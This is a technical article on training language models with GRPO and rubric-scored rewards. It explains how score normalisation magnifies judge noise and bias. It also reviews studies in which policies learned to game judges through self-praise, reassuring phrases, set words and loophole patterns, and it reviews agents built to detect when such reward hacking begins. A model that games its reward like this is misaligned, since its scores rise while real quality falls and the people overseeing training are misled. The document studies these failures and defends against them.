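The top row could describe one correct answer among seven useless ones. In the middle row, eight good answers differ by a single point on a 20-point rubric, and GRPO reinforces the best one as strongly as the correct answer in the top row. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, with *G* − 1 in place of *G*, gives the best answer an advantage of 2.47 in both rows.) A gap of 0.001 would have the same effect as a gap of 0.05, and the advantages are zero only when all the scores are exactly tied.

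### Judge noise at full strength

That one point may be a mistake. If eight answers are equally good and the judge wrongly marks one more criterion as met in one of them, the policy receives the strongest push possible in a group of eight, towards whatever that answer contains.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus an independent error, so the variance within a group is roughly the sum of the quality and error variances. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the quality of the answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.20 early in training, errors make up about 6% of the variance. Later, most answers score near the top, and the score hardly separates them (*saturation*). If the standard deviation of quality is then only 0.025, errors make up 80% of the variance.

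Scoring errors can also reverse the direction of an update. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this problem for judges whose scores shift with how an answer is presented. If an answer's true quality is one standard deviation above its group's mean and the errors are normally distributed, GRPO gives it a positive advantage almost always in the early group of this example, but only about 70% of the time in the late group. In the remaining cases, training makes the answer less likely even though it is better than average.

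Dividing by the standard deviation never changes an advantage's sign, so it does not cause those reversals. It also leaves the ratio of noise to signal within a group unchanged. It does change how much the group counts relative to the other prompts in the batch. The late group pushes the policy as hard as the early one, when without the division it would push about a quarter as hard.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation matters more for rubric scores than for the right-or-wrong rewards that researchers mostly use it with. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation for 0/1 rewards as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where *k* of the *G* answers are correct. For eight answers it is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division can weight one group at most 1.5 times as heavily as another. On a 20-point rubric scaled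 to 0–1, the standard deviation can be as low as 0.017, and one group can be weighted 30 times as heavily as another.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tests what happens when GRPO magnifies a small reward. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based simulator and added a small bonus for predicting the next observation. Completing a task gave a reward of 10, while the bonus could change the total for a whole attempt by no more than its coefficient, set at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. In groups where every attempt failed, nearly all the variation in reward came from the bonus, and GRPO scaled it to advantages of about 7 to 9 at all three settings. (These exceed 2.65 because the software pooled up to 200 steps for each comparison.) All three agents learned to predict their observations almost perfectly, but their success rates fell to 0% or 1%. When Wang removed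 only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

The experiment shows that making a reward small gives no protection under GRPO. It doesn't measure how often rubric training fails in this way, because a program computed the bonus. Wang is an independent researcher, and the work is a preprint.

Other evidence is milder. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies models that recommend lists of items and are rewarded by the share of respondents who had named an item. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can give an item named by one respondent in 40 the same weight as an item named by all of them, though the paper treats this 40-fold amplification as a worst case. One run with this reward diverged, but another trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of the lists. With a two-billion-parameter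 model, the division improved results.

### Keeping the size of the gap

The simplest remedy is to leave the division out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed this in a variant they call Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". The advantage becomes

$$A_i=r_i-\mu$$

The best answer in the group at 0.90 now has an advantage of 0.044, and the single success among seven zeros has one of 0.875, so the twentyfold difference between the gaps is back. The updates also depend on the reward's range again. Scoring from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 makes them ten times as large, which changes the balance with the KL penalty.

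Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation to correct a bias towards very easy and very hard questions, whose rewards are nearly all 1 or nearly all 0. It also omits the division by the length of each answer, which had penalised long wrong answers less than short ones. In a test that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a program checking the answers, Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Because both changes were made together, the result is only weak evidence about the effect of removing the standard deviation alone. The same is true of the earlier HealthBench run in which Dr. GRPO scored higher than ordinary GRPO.

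Leaving out the division also shrinks the updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the reduction at nearly a factor of three when one answer in eight is correct. For the group at 0.90 it is a factor of 60, so prompts the policy already handles well have almost no influence on it. This is desirable only if the remaining differences in score are noise rather than real differences in quality.

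Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, keep the division but apply it earlier. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, is for training with several rewards at once. In ordinary GRPO, a developer adds the rewards together and standardises the sum. With two answers and two 0/1 rewards, totals of 0 and 1 then give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although in the second case the better answer earned both rewards. GDPO standardises each reward across the group, multiplies the results by their weights, and adds them:

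$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

It then standardises these sums over the whole batch, which keeps update sizes steady without equalising the groups. Totals of 0 and 2 now produce advantages twice as large as totals of 0 and 1.

Each criterion in a rubric can serve as one reward. Suppose the answers in the group at 0.90 differ on one criterion with 5% of the total weight. The best answer's advantage before the batch step is then 0.05 × 2.65, or 0.13. An answer that alone meets every criterion gets 2.65, so the twentyfold difference remains here too.

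GDPO also changes how much each criterion counts. In a group of eight answers, meeting a criterion that no other answer meets is worth 1.5 times as much as meeting an equally weighted criterion that half the answers meet. The single answer may have met a hard requirement, or the judge may have made an error, and GDPO gives the same extra weight in both cases.

The paper also claims that GDPO gives different advantages to answers with equal totals. In its example, two answers earn only the first reward and a third answer earns only the second. With equal weights, however, the two standardised rewards are opposites and cancel, so all three advantages are still zero. With three or more rewards, GDPO can break such ties in favour of the answers that met the rarer criteria.

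In five training runs on a task where a small model calls external programs, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both the correctness and the format of the calls. GRPO without the standard deviation did as well as GDPO on correctness but failed to learn the format reliably. Liu, Dong and colleagues used two or three rewards that programs could check, whereas a rubric may require a dozen verdicts from a fallible judge. *V-Rubrics* (2026) applies the idea to rubrics for questions about images. It standardises each positive criterion separately and credits only the text up to the sentence that the judge cited as evidence.

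### Penalties and the floor of the range

Clipping is one of the operations that GRPO does not cancel, and it matters most for rubrics with penalties. Take a rubric with three positive criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2, and a penalty of 4 for harmful advice. An answer's total *S* can run from −4 to 10. One way to confine it to the range from 0 to 1 is to divide by the positive weights and clip, and another is to shift the total and divide by the sum of the absolute weights:

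$$r_{\mathrm{clip}}=\max\!\left(0,\frac{S}{10}\right),\qquad r_{\mathrm{norm}}=\frac{S+4}{14}$$

| Answer | *S* | Clipped | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three criteria, harmless | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meets all three criteria, harmful | 6 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Meets only the criterion worth 3, harmless | 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Empty, harmless | 0 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Meets only the criterion worth 3, harmful | −1 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
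| Empty, harmful | −4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Clipping gives the last three answers the same score. If a prompt is hard and every answer in the group is one of those three types, the answers all tie and the policy learns nothing about avoiding harm, even though the judge detected the harm. Normalising gives the three types different scores. This amounts to replacing the penalty with a positive criterion worth 4 points for giving no harmful advice, much as Gunjal and colleagues did when they reworded their pitfalls.

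With the normalised score, an answer with no content earns 0.29. This does no harm under GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes the offset, but it inflates average scores on prompts whose rubrics contain many penalties. A developer who uses GRPO could also leave the score unclipped, as *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does when it divides by the positive weights and lets the result go negative. A score that ranges from −0.4 to 1 gives the same advantages as the normalised score, because each is a straight-line function of the other.

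HealthBench, whose criteria carry between −10 and 10 points, appears to clip only the final average. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows what it describes as the official protocol, which divides the points for each conversation by the maximum positive points, allows a negative result, averages over all conversations and clips the mean. *InclusionMed* (2026) and *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) give the same order of steps for HealthBench Professional, a later version. But *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a third-party evaluation of a medical assistant, prints pseudocode that clips the score of every answer.

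HealthBench reports one final number, so it can clip the average score across conversations. GRPO requires a reward for every answer, so a developer who turns a HealthBench rubric into a reward can't copy that step. Clipping each answer instead would discard penalties that the benchmark counts. For example, if two conversations score −0.4 and 0.6, clipping the average gives 0.1, while clipping each score at 0 before averaging gives 0.3.

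### Groups with identical rewards

When all the answers in a group tie, the developer has paid for the answers and the judging, but the policy learns nothing from the rewards. Under 0/1 rewards this happens often. If a policy solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts ties with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight ties, with all attempts succeeding or all failing, is under 1% at *p* = 0.5 but 43% at *p* = 0.9. Bay and Yearick calculated an average chance of a tie of 44% over about 216,000 mathematics problems with known success rates. DAPO, a method related to GRPO, discards tied groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

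Rubrics produce more distinct scores, so ties should be less common. *ARBOR* (2026), a method for training search agents, added rubric scores to a reward for the final answer. Rewards then differed within 32% to 42% of the groups with identical outcomes. In the earlier comparison of yes-or-no verdicts with ratings, full ties were rare as long as the judge checked each criterion separately. A rubric that scores a single dimension can still produce many ties, as a later section shows.

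Ties were more common in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer prompts and to write rubrics in alternating phases. The paper tested the model on 100 fixed prompts at five points in training. Up to step 800, between 27% and 32% of groups tied, and at step 1,000, 44% did. The judge read the whole rubric and returned one overall score, which may partly explain why ties were more common than in the previous experiment.

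A tie can mean that the answers are nearly the same, or that the rubric misses the differences between them. To tell which, Chen and colleagues measure how much the answers in a tied or nearly tied group vary in wording and meaning. The system skips these groups, but if the answers vary a good deal, it also stores a pair of them to train the rubric writer later. Chen and colleagues call a group "saturated" only if it has little variation *and* a high average. A group in which every answer scores 0.6 also provides no training signal, but its scores could still rise considerably.

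### Errors among the best answers

If a rubric no longer separates the best answers, a developer can try to write one that does. In *Chasing the Tail* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy matters most in telling the best answers apart.

Their theory describes every answer by its rank among the starting model's answers to the same prompt, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The proxy reward contains the same ranks, but may assign them to the wrong answers. Let *q*(*u*) be the true rank of the answer that the proxy ranks at *u*. The optimal policy under a KL penalty then has an average true rank of

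$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

The exponential gives nearly all the weight to the answers the proxy scores highest. With β = 0.1, a correct proxy yields an average true rank of 0.90. If the proxy reverses the order of the worse half of the answers, the average is still 0.90 after rounding, but it falls to 0.60 if the proxy reverses the better half instead. The divergence from the starting model is the same in all three cases, so a developer could not tell them apart by watching the KL penalty.

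Under the formula, the result depends on the true quality of whatever the proxy ranks highest, which may include a poor answer with an exploit in it. This conclusion is slightly broader than the one about telling excellent answers from great ones. The theory also assumes a continuous score without ties, which rubrics don't provide. It further assumes that the algorithm uses the reward without rescaling it, but GRPO rescales it.

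GPT-4.1 first writes rubric criteria from the prompt alone. It then receives two strong answers from other models, looks for what distinguishes them, and adds or rewrites criteria to reflect the differences. The longer version repeats this revision, each time with the two answers from a pool that score highest under the current rubric.

One prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and pain near the inner corner of the eye. Both sample answers correctly diagnose a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. Only one calls for urgent imaging to confirm it. The refined rubric adds that requirement, among other changes, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

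Zhang and colleagues used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from sixteen leading models. The win rates and HealthBench scores in the table are for policies trained on medical prompts. GPT-4.1 compared their answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished model from the same base. The last two columns show how often the rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's judgment of which of two answers was better.

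| Rubric | Win rate (%) | HealthBench | Agreement, stronger answers (%) | Agreement, weaker answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 21.7 | 0.300 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 22.4 | 0.291 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 26.5 | 0.316 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4 | 0.335 | **49.2** | 68.9 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | **34.4** | **0.351** | 47.9 | **69.8** |

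Win rates rose in the same order on general and financial prompts. In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics refined with one pair, peaked early and then declined. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four diverse pairs kept their gains for much longer.

Every tie counted as an error, so agreement below 50% does not mean that a rubric did worse than guessing. The figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from breaking ties and how much from ordering answers better. More criteria alone don't seem to explain the gains, because refinement with a good pair also edits the rubric and had little effect. Accuracy on strong answers can't fully explain them either, because the rubric with the best agreement on those answers did not produce the best policy.

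GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the responses for the win rates. The researchers chose this to remove disagreement between rubric writer and evaluator, but the win rates therefore partly measure how well a policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench's criteria come from physicians, so the rise in its score from 0.300 to 0.351 is more persuasive. On the same medical prompts, a conventional reward model trained on the policy's own answers reached a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304, and the unrefined rubric did no better.

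### Leaving a saturated reward alone

A developer could also accept saturation. When all the answers in a group get exactly the same score, the rewards don't change the policy, which is safe if the judge can no longer tell the answers apart. Wang shows algebraically that a bonus stops driving the updates once it no longer varies within a group, and in his experiments a bonus that saturated in this way did not cause a collapse.

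Adding artificial differences between rewards can make training less effective. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) added one to three artificial zero rewards to groups in which every answer was correct, which gave all the real answers positive advantages. With a four-billion-parameter model, the average benchmark score was 38.7 with ordinary GRPO and between 32.9 and 36.6 with the added zeros. The zeros made the advantages larger but did not indicate which answer was better. Comparing two strong answers, as in *Chasing the Tail*, can provide that information.

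Ding and colleagues object that a saturated rubric stalls learning and leaves room for superficial shortcuts. Stalling is a real problem on any prompt where better answers exist. The danger of shortcuts seems greater just before full saturation, when one answer in the group still scores slightly higher and GRPO turns that small difference into a large advantage. For the same reason, the flat top of a reward such as Preference as Reward restrains GRPO less than one might expect. If seven answers are five points ahead of the reference and one is ten points ahead, all eight receive almost equal rewards, but the best one has an advantage of 2.65.

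The judge's scale therefore affects whether the reward can stop producing updates when answers are equally good. Yes-or-no verdicts often produce exact ties, which result in no update if the whole group ties. Probability-weighted ratings almost never tie, so a group of equally good answers keeps producing full-sized updates from tiny differences in score. In the earlier comparison of formats, finer ratings helped mainly with the larger judge, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

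Before refining a saturated rubric, a developer can have the judge grade the same answers several times. If one answer's scores vary between gradings about as much as scores vary between answers, the differences between answers are mostly noise, and the developer can count small gaps as ties or switch to Dr. GRPO. Regrading will not expose an error that the judge makes every time. To find those errors, someone has to read the highest-scoring answers or give them to a reference judge.

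## How a policy finds and amplifies a judge's biases

If a judge gives undeserved credit for the same thing every time, a policy can learn to earn it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates such errors from random ones by writing the judge's score as a sum:

$$J(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, *B* is the amount the judge's biases add to or subtract from the score, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking means that the average of *B* rises while average quality does not.

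Training affects the three parts differently. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how optimisation under a KL penalty changes the share of answers that have some feature. If the starting share is *p* and the penalty β is large, the change is roughly

$$\Delta p\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\bigl(\bar r_{\mathrm{with}}-\bar r_{\mathrm{without}}\bigr)$$

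where the bracket holds the difference in average reward between answers with the feature and answers without it. Noise unrelated to the feature adds nothing to that difference. Nor does a bias that raises every score equally. For the same reason, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for a *widening* gap between the training judge and a stronger one, since a constant bias in either judge cannot widen it.

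That leaves biases towards features that only some answers have. If the judge adds a bonus α for a feature, and answers with the feature are worse by *c* on average, the bracket equals α − *c*, so the feature spreads whenever α > *c*. A friendly closing phrase barely lowers quality, so even a small bonus is enough. But the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.01 for a feature found in 1% of answers and 0.25 for one found in half of them, so a rare feature spreads slowly at first and then accelerates.

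### A judge with a known bias

In an ordinary training run nobody can observe *B*, because real biases overlap and the true quality is unknown. Xuekang Wang, Zhuoyuan Hao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese universities, avoided the problem by adding a bias themselves. Their system is called CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. One copy of the model Qwen3.5-27B grades each answer against its rubric and returns a "clean" score. Another copy checks for one chosen feature and returns *b* = 1 if it finds it and 0 if not. The policy's reward is

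$$J_{\mathrm{biased}}=J_{\mathrm{clean}}+\alpha\,b,\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

The clean score leaves out the bonus but still includes the judge's own biases. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That difference is small compared with a bonus of 0.5 but larger than the gap between Answers A and B in the bicarbonate example.

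The researchers tested bonuses for four features: particular words, a tone of blessing or reassurance, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. For each feature, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following prompts, and separately on HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean reward levelled off or fell. The policy never exploited the bonus for tone on VerInstruct or the bonus for format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the policy didn't find these features in time because they were too rare in those domains.

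To date the onset of hacking, they tracked two signals, both smoothed over five steps:

- the average gap between the biased and the clean score
- the share of high-scoring answers (0.99 or more, bonus included) in which simple matching rules found the feature

Onset is the earliest step at which the gap and the share both reach their thresholds. The gap threshold is 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, and the share threshold is 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. Each of the twelve combinations gives a candidate step, and the most frequent candidate is the reference onset.

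With α at 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of all answers receive the bonus, so the habit is already well established by the measured onset. The other signal is inflated by its definition, because an answer with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while an answer without it needs 0.99. Five of the researchers also labelled 120 answers without knowing which step they came from, and pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average. People can evidently recognise the features, but this doesn't confirm the onset dates.

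### Which biases the policy found first

The CHERRL researchers expected the policy to find a bias sooner if its feature already tended to appear in good answers. They measured this tendency with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, counting an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5. For example, if 20 of 100 good answers and 30 of 100 poor ones contain the feature, the odds are 20/80 and 30/70, and their ratio is 0.58. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups.

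| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

The pattern makes sense because early training reinforces everything in good answers. A feature that good answers share therefore becomes more common even without the bonus, and each new appearance then earns the bonus too. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the clean score discouraged it while the bonus encouraged it.

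Still, six runs are few, and the paper's follow-up weakens the case. The researchers repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the relationship held. But at both settings, format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet its onset came more than 180 steps later. Even with the original bonus, computing the ratios over the first 30 steps reverses their order. The two runs use different datasets, which may explain some of this, but the six runs in the table also differ in dataset.

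What the odds ratio leaves out is how common the feature is to begin with. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied both factors by adding known errors to an exact checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed where it ended. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing a certain phrase, the result depended on the phrase:

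- Common phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers made training collapse.
- Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers died out.
- Rare phrases that tended to appear in right answers spread, and accuracy stalled below its usual level.

In CHERRL, self-praise spread despite its low odds ratio. One difference is that Egashira and colleagues' checker gave correct answers no extra reward for the phrase, while CHERRL adds its bonus to good and bad answers alike.

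*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured frequency directly, using flaws that real judges already had. Its seven judges compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer rather than scoring them against a rubric. Before training, the researchers estimated how often the policy produced each of 14 known patterns and how often the judge wrongly accepted it, then multiplied the two to get the pattern's *exposure*. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about six undeserved rewards per step, while one that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about two. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's rate of wrong acceptance alone predicted the first pattern in only six of those runs.

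Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the policy on the patterns to make them more common. Without this fine-tuning, the patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and the policy exploited none of them in 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard prompts, where an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group. GRPO gave accepted exploits about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones.

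If frequency matters as much in CHERRL, the onset steps may mostly reflect how often the policy happened to write each feature early on. That would also fit the researchers' explanation for the two runs without hacking.

### Growth after discovery

In five of the six hacked runs, the rate of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. The exception was format. To find out why, the CHERRL researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature 300 times. It succeeded in 100% of attempts for words, 98.7% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. They conclude that a policy is slow to amplify features it has difficulty producing.

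Difficulty surely plays some part, since a failed attempt earns no bonus. But a failure rate of one third seems too low to explain why the format spread so much more slowly than the words. The words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps, while the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. The policy isn't asked for the format during training, and a partial version earns nothing, so its success rate may be far below the 66% seen with instructions. With only one hacked format run, it is hard to say more.

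### What the hacking cost

The researchers tested the trained policies on IFBench, which measures instruction-following, or on HealthBench.

| Training reward | IFBench, after VerInstruct training | HealthBench, after HealthBench training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | **33.3** | **47.4** |
| With bonus for words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With bonus for tone | no hacking | 43.2 |
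| With bonus for format | 27.3 | no hacking |
| With bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

After VerInstruct training, every hacked policy did worse than the model it started from. On HealthBench, the bonuses for words and tone prevented most of the improvement that clean training would have produced, but the policy still ended slightly above its starting point. Self-praise did the most damage on both datasets, even though the policy discovered it last.

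The damage was harder to see on Arena-Hard, where a language model chooses between two answers. The policy trained to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained on clean scores. The researchers suspect that the evaluating model favored the same habits. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in graders, describes a more serious case in which policies trained against judges that reason before grading also received inflated scores from the stronger model used to evaluate them.

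### The size of the bonus

A bonus of 0.5 would be worth 8.5 of the 17 points on the bicarbonate rubric, where no single criterion is worth more than 5. Including the feature would raise Answer A, which has a dangerous dose, from 0.47 to 0.97, far above the safer Answer B at 0.53. The clean score can't exceed 1, so the bonus is worth half the maximum clean score and the total can't exceed 1.5. Each answer can receive the bonus only once.

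Under GRPO, however, the share of the total matters less than the size of the bonus relative to the differences in clean score within a group. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the clean scores and *p* the share of the group's answers with the feature. If the feature is unrelated to the clean score, the average advantage of answers with it exceeds that of the others by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s^2+\alpha^2p(1-p)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(s/\alpha)^2+p(1-p)}}$$

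so only the ratio of *s* to α counts. For one answer in a group of eight, this gives:

| Spread of clean scores (*s*) | α = 0.05 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.34 | 1.93 | 2.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.70 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
| 0.01 | 2.59 | 3.01 | 3.02 | 3.02 |

GRPO magnifies a small bias in a nearly saturated group, just as it magnifies judge noise. A bonus of 0.05 in such a group pushes the policy as hard as a bonus of 1.0 does in a group whose clean scores are widely spread.

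CHERRL's experiments with other values of α fit this only loosely. For words on HealthBench, raising the bonus α from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to 91 and then 70. The feature reached 20% prevalence at steps 139, 93 and 80. For format on VerInstruct, the onset moved from step 316 to 301 and then 262, but prevalence reached 20% at about step 170 and 30% at about step 311 with all three bonuses. The earlier onset on VerInstruct may come from how onset is defined. If the thresholds stayed the same, a gap of 0.10 required a third of all answers to earn the bonus at α = 0.3, but only a tenth at α = 1.0.

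The researchers also report that α hardly affects how fast a feature spreads after onset. This holds for format, but for words, the rise from 20% to 60% took 29 steps with the smallest bonus, compared with 18 and 20 with the larger ones. They tested no bonus below 0.3, so a bonus worth a single rubric point remains untested.

### Finding the onset without the clean score

Developers don't have a clean score to compare with. In CHERRL, the step at which hacking begins is known, so the researchers could test whether someone could find the hacking from ordinary training logs. They built a detection agent, RHDA, that sees only the step number, prompt, answer, rubric and overall score. It samples answers from across the run, guesses what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears, then searches more closely around the steps where it becomes common.

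They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a simple monitor that examined three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time. The table gives the total distance from the reference onset over the runs in which the detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | Total error (steps) | Runs missed, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | **120** | 0 |
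| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 0 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 217 | 3 |
| Step-by-step monitor, with scores | 300 | 3 |

The format run accounts for 82 of RHDA's 120 steps of total error, though its estimate of step 383 still fell within the range of candidate onsets. In the other five runs, RHDA was off by 4 to 16 steps. The comparison using the same Qwen model suggests that the search procedure helps, and a run cost about five cents. When allowed few tool calls, the agent tended to place the onset too late, after the feature was already everywhere. In one development trace, an agent compared the start of the run with the end and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

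The agent was better at identifying when hacking occurred than what kind it was. For example, it attributed the hacking in the "words" run on HealthBench to growing length, though it cited the right phrase as evidence. A developer who acted on that label would correct the wrong thing. More importantly, all six test runs contained hacking, so the agent's false alarm rate on healthy runs is unknown.

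### Injected and natural biases

CHERRL's bonus is the same size for every prompt, is either given in full or not at all, and covers one feature per run, whereas natural biases are less uniform. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which concerns learned reward models, assumes several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. CHERRL's account implies that a policy should find such features early, because they appear in good answers.

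A bonus of 0.5 may be realistic, since some judges credit answers that lack the required content. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that stricter regrading cut one rubric-trained policy's average score from 0.830 to 0.404.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the closest look at how natural biases pass from a judge into a policy. Yue and Vance trained models of seven to eight billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. One judge, set to accept only 35% of answers, tended to reject answers about the capitals of former states. The 750 training questions included twelve such capitals that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, when tested on new questions, Llama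 declined to name 98% of the former capitals it had known.

The judge's own doubt was milder than that. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, just below its cut-off of 98%. Another judge's bias against answers about former states became close to a rule in the policy trained with it. The judge rejected 84% of correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, while the policy refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

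To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied one judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting and changed only those on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of unseen questions about former capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. By contrast, when a judge rewarded particular wrong answers, the policy memorised them for those questions, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Isolated errors therefore act much like the noise in CHERRL's formula, while errors shared by a whole kind of question act like the bias.

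In CHERRL's formula, however, the bias depends only on the answer, while here it depended on the question. Averaging over judges would not have removed the bias either, because the judges shared it. With a majority vote of five judges, the policies still lost at least 85% of the former capitals. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the loss. A detector would have to compare one kind of question with another to find it in a training log, and none of CHERRL's four features required that comparison.

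## Weak judges and incomplete rubrics in training

An answer can earn an undeserved score because the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or because the rubric omits what is wrong with the answer, as happened with Answer C's invented warning. A better judge should help with the first problem but not the second, where the judge already applies every criterion correctly.

A developer who looks only at the training reward can't tell judge errors from gaps in the rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured them separately at Scale AI. They had stronger judges apply the same rubrics to the same answers to find judge errors, then compare answers without seeing a rubric to find gaps in the rubrics. The training judges' errors arose on their own, unlike the biases injected in CHERRL.

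### Two judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated from reference answers. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs far more to run. All other settings were the same.

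The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the researchers compared the verdicts of several possible judges with the panel's majority verdict on answers to 1,000 prompts in each domain. The table gives percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Agrees: medicine | Agrees: science | Wrongly accepts: medicine | Wrongly accepts: science | Wrongly rejects: medicine | Wrongly rejects: science |
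|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With a wrong acceptance rate of 10%, a large share of the judge's acceptances are wrong at the start of training, because the untrained policy meets few criteria. If the panel accepts 30% of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini accepts 33.5% of them, and nearly a third of its acceptances are wrong.

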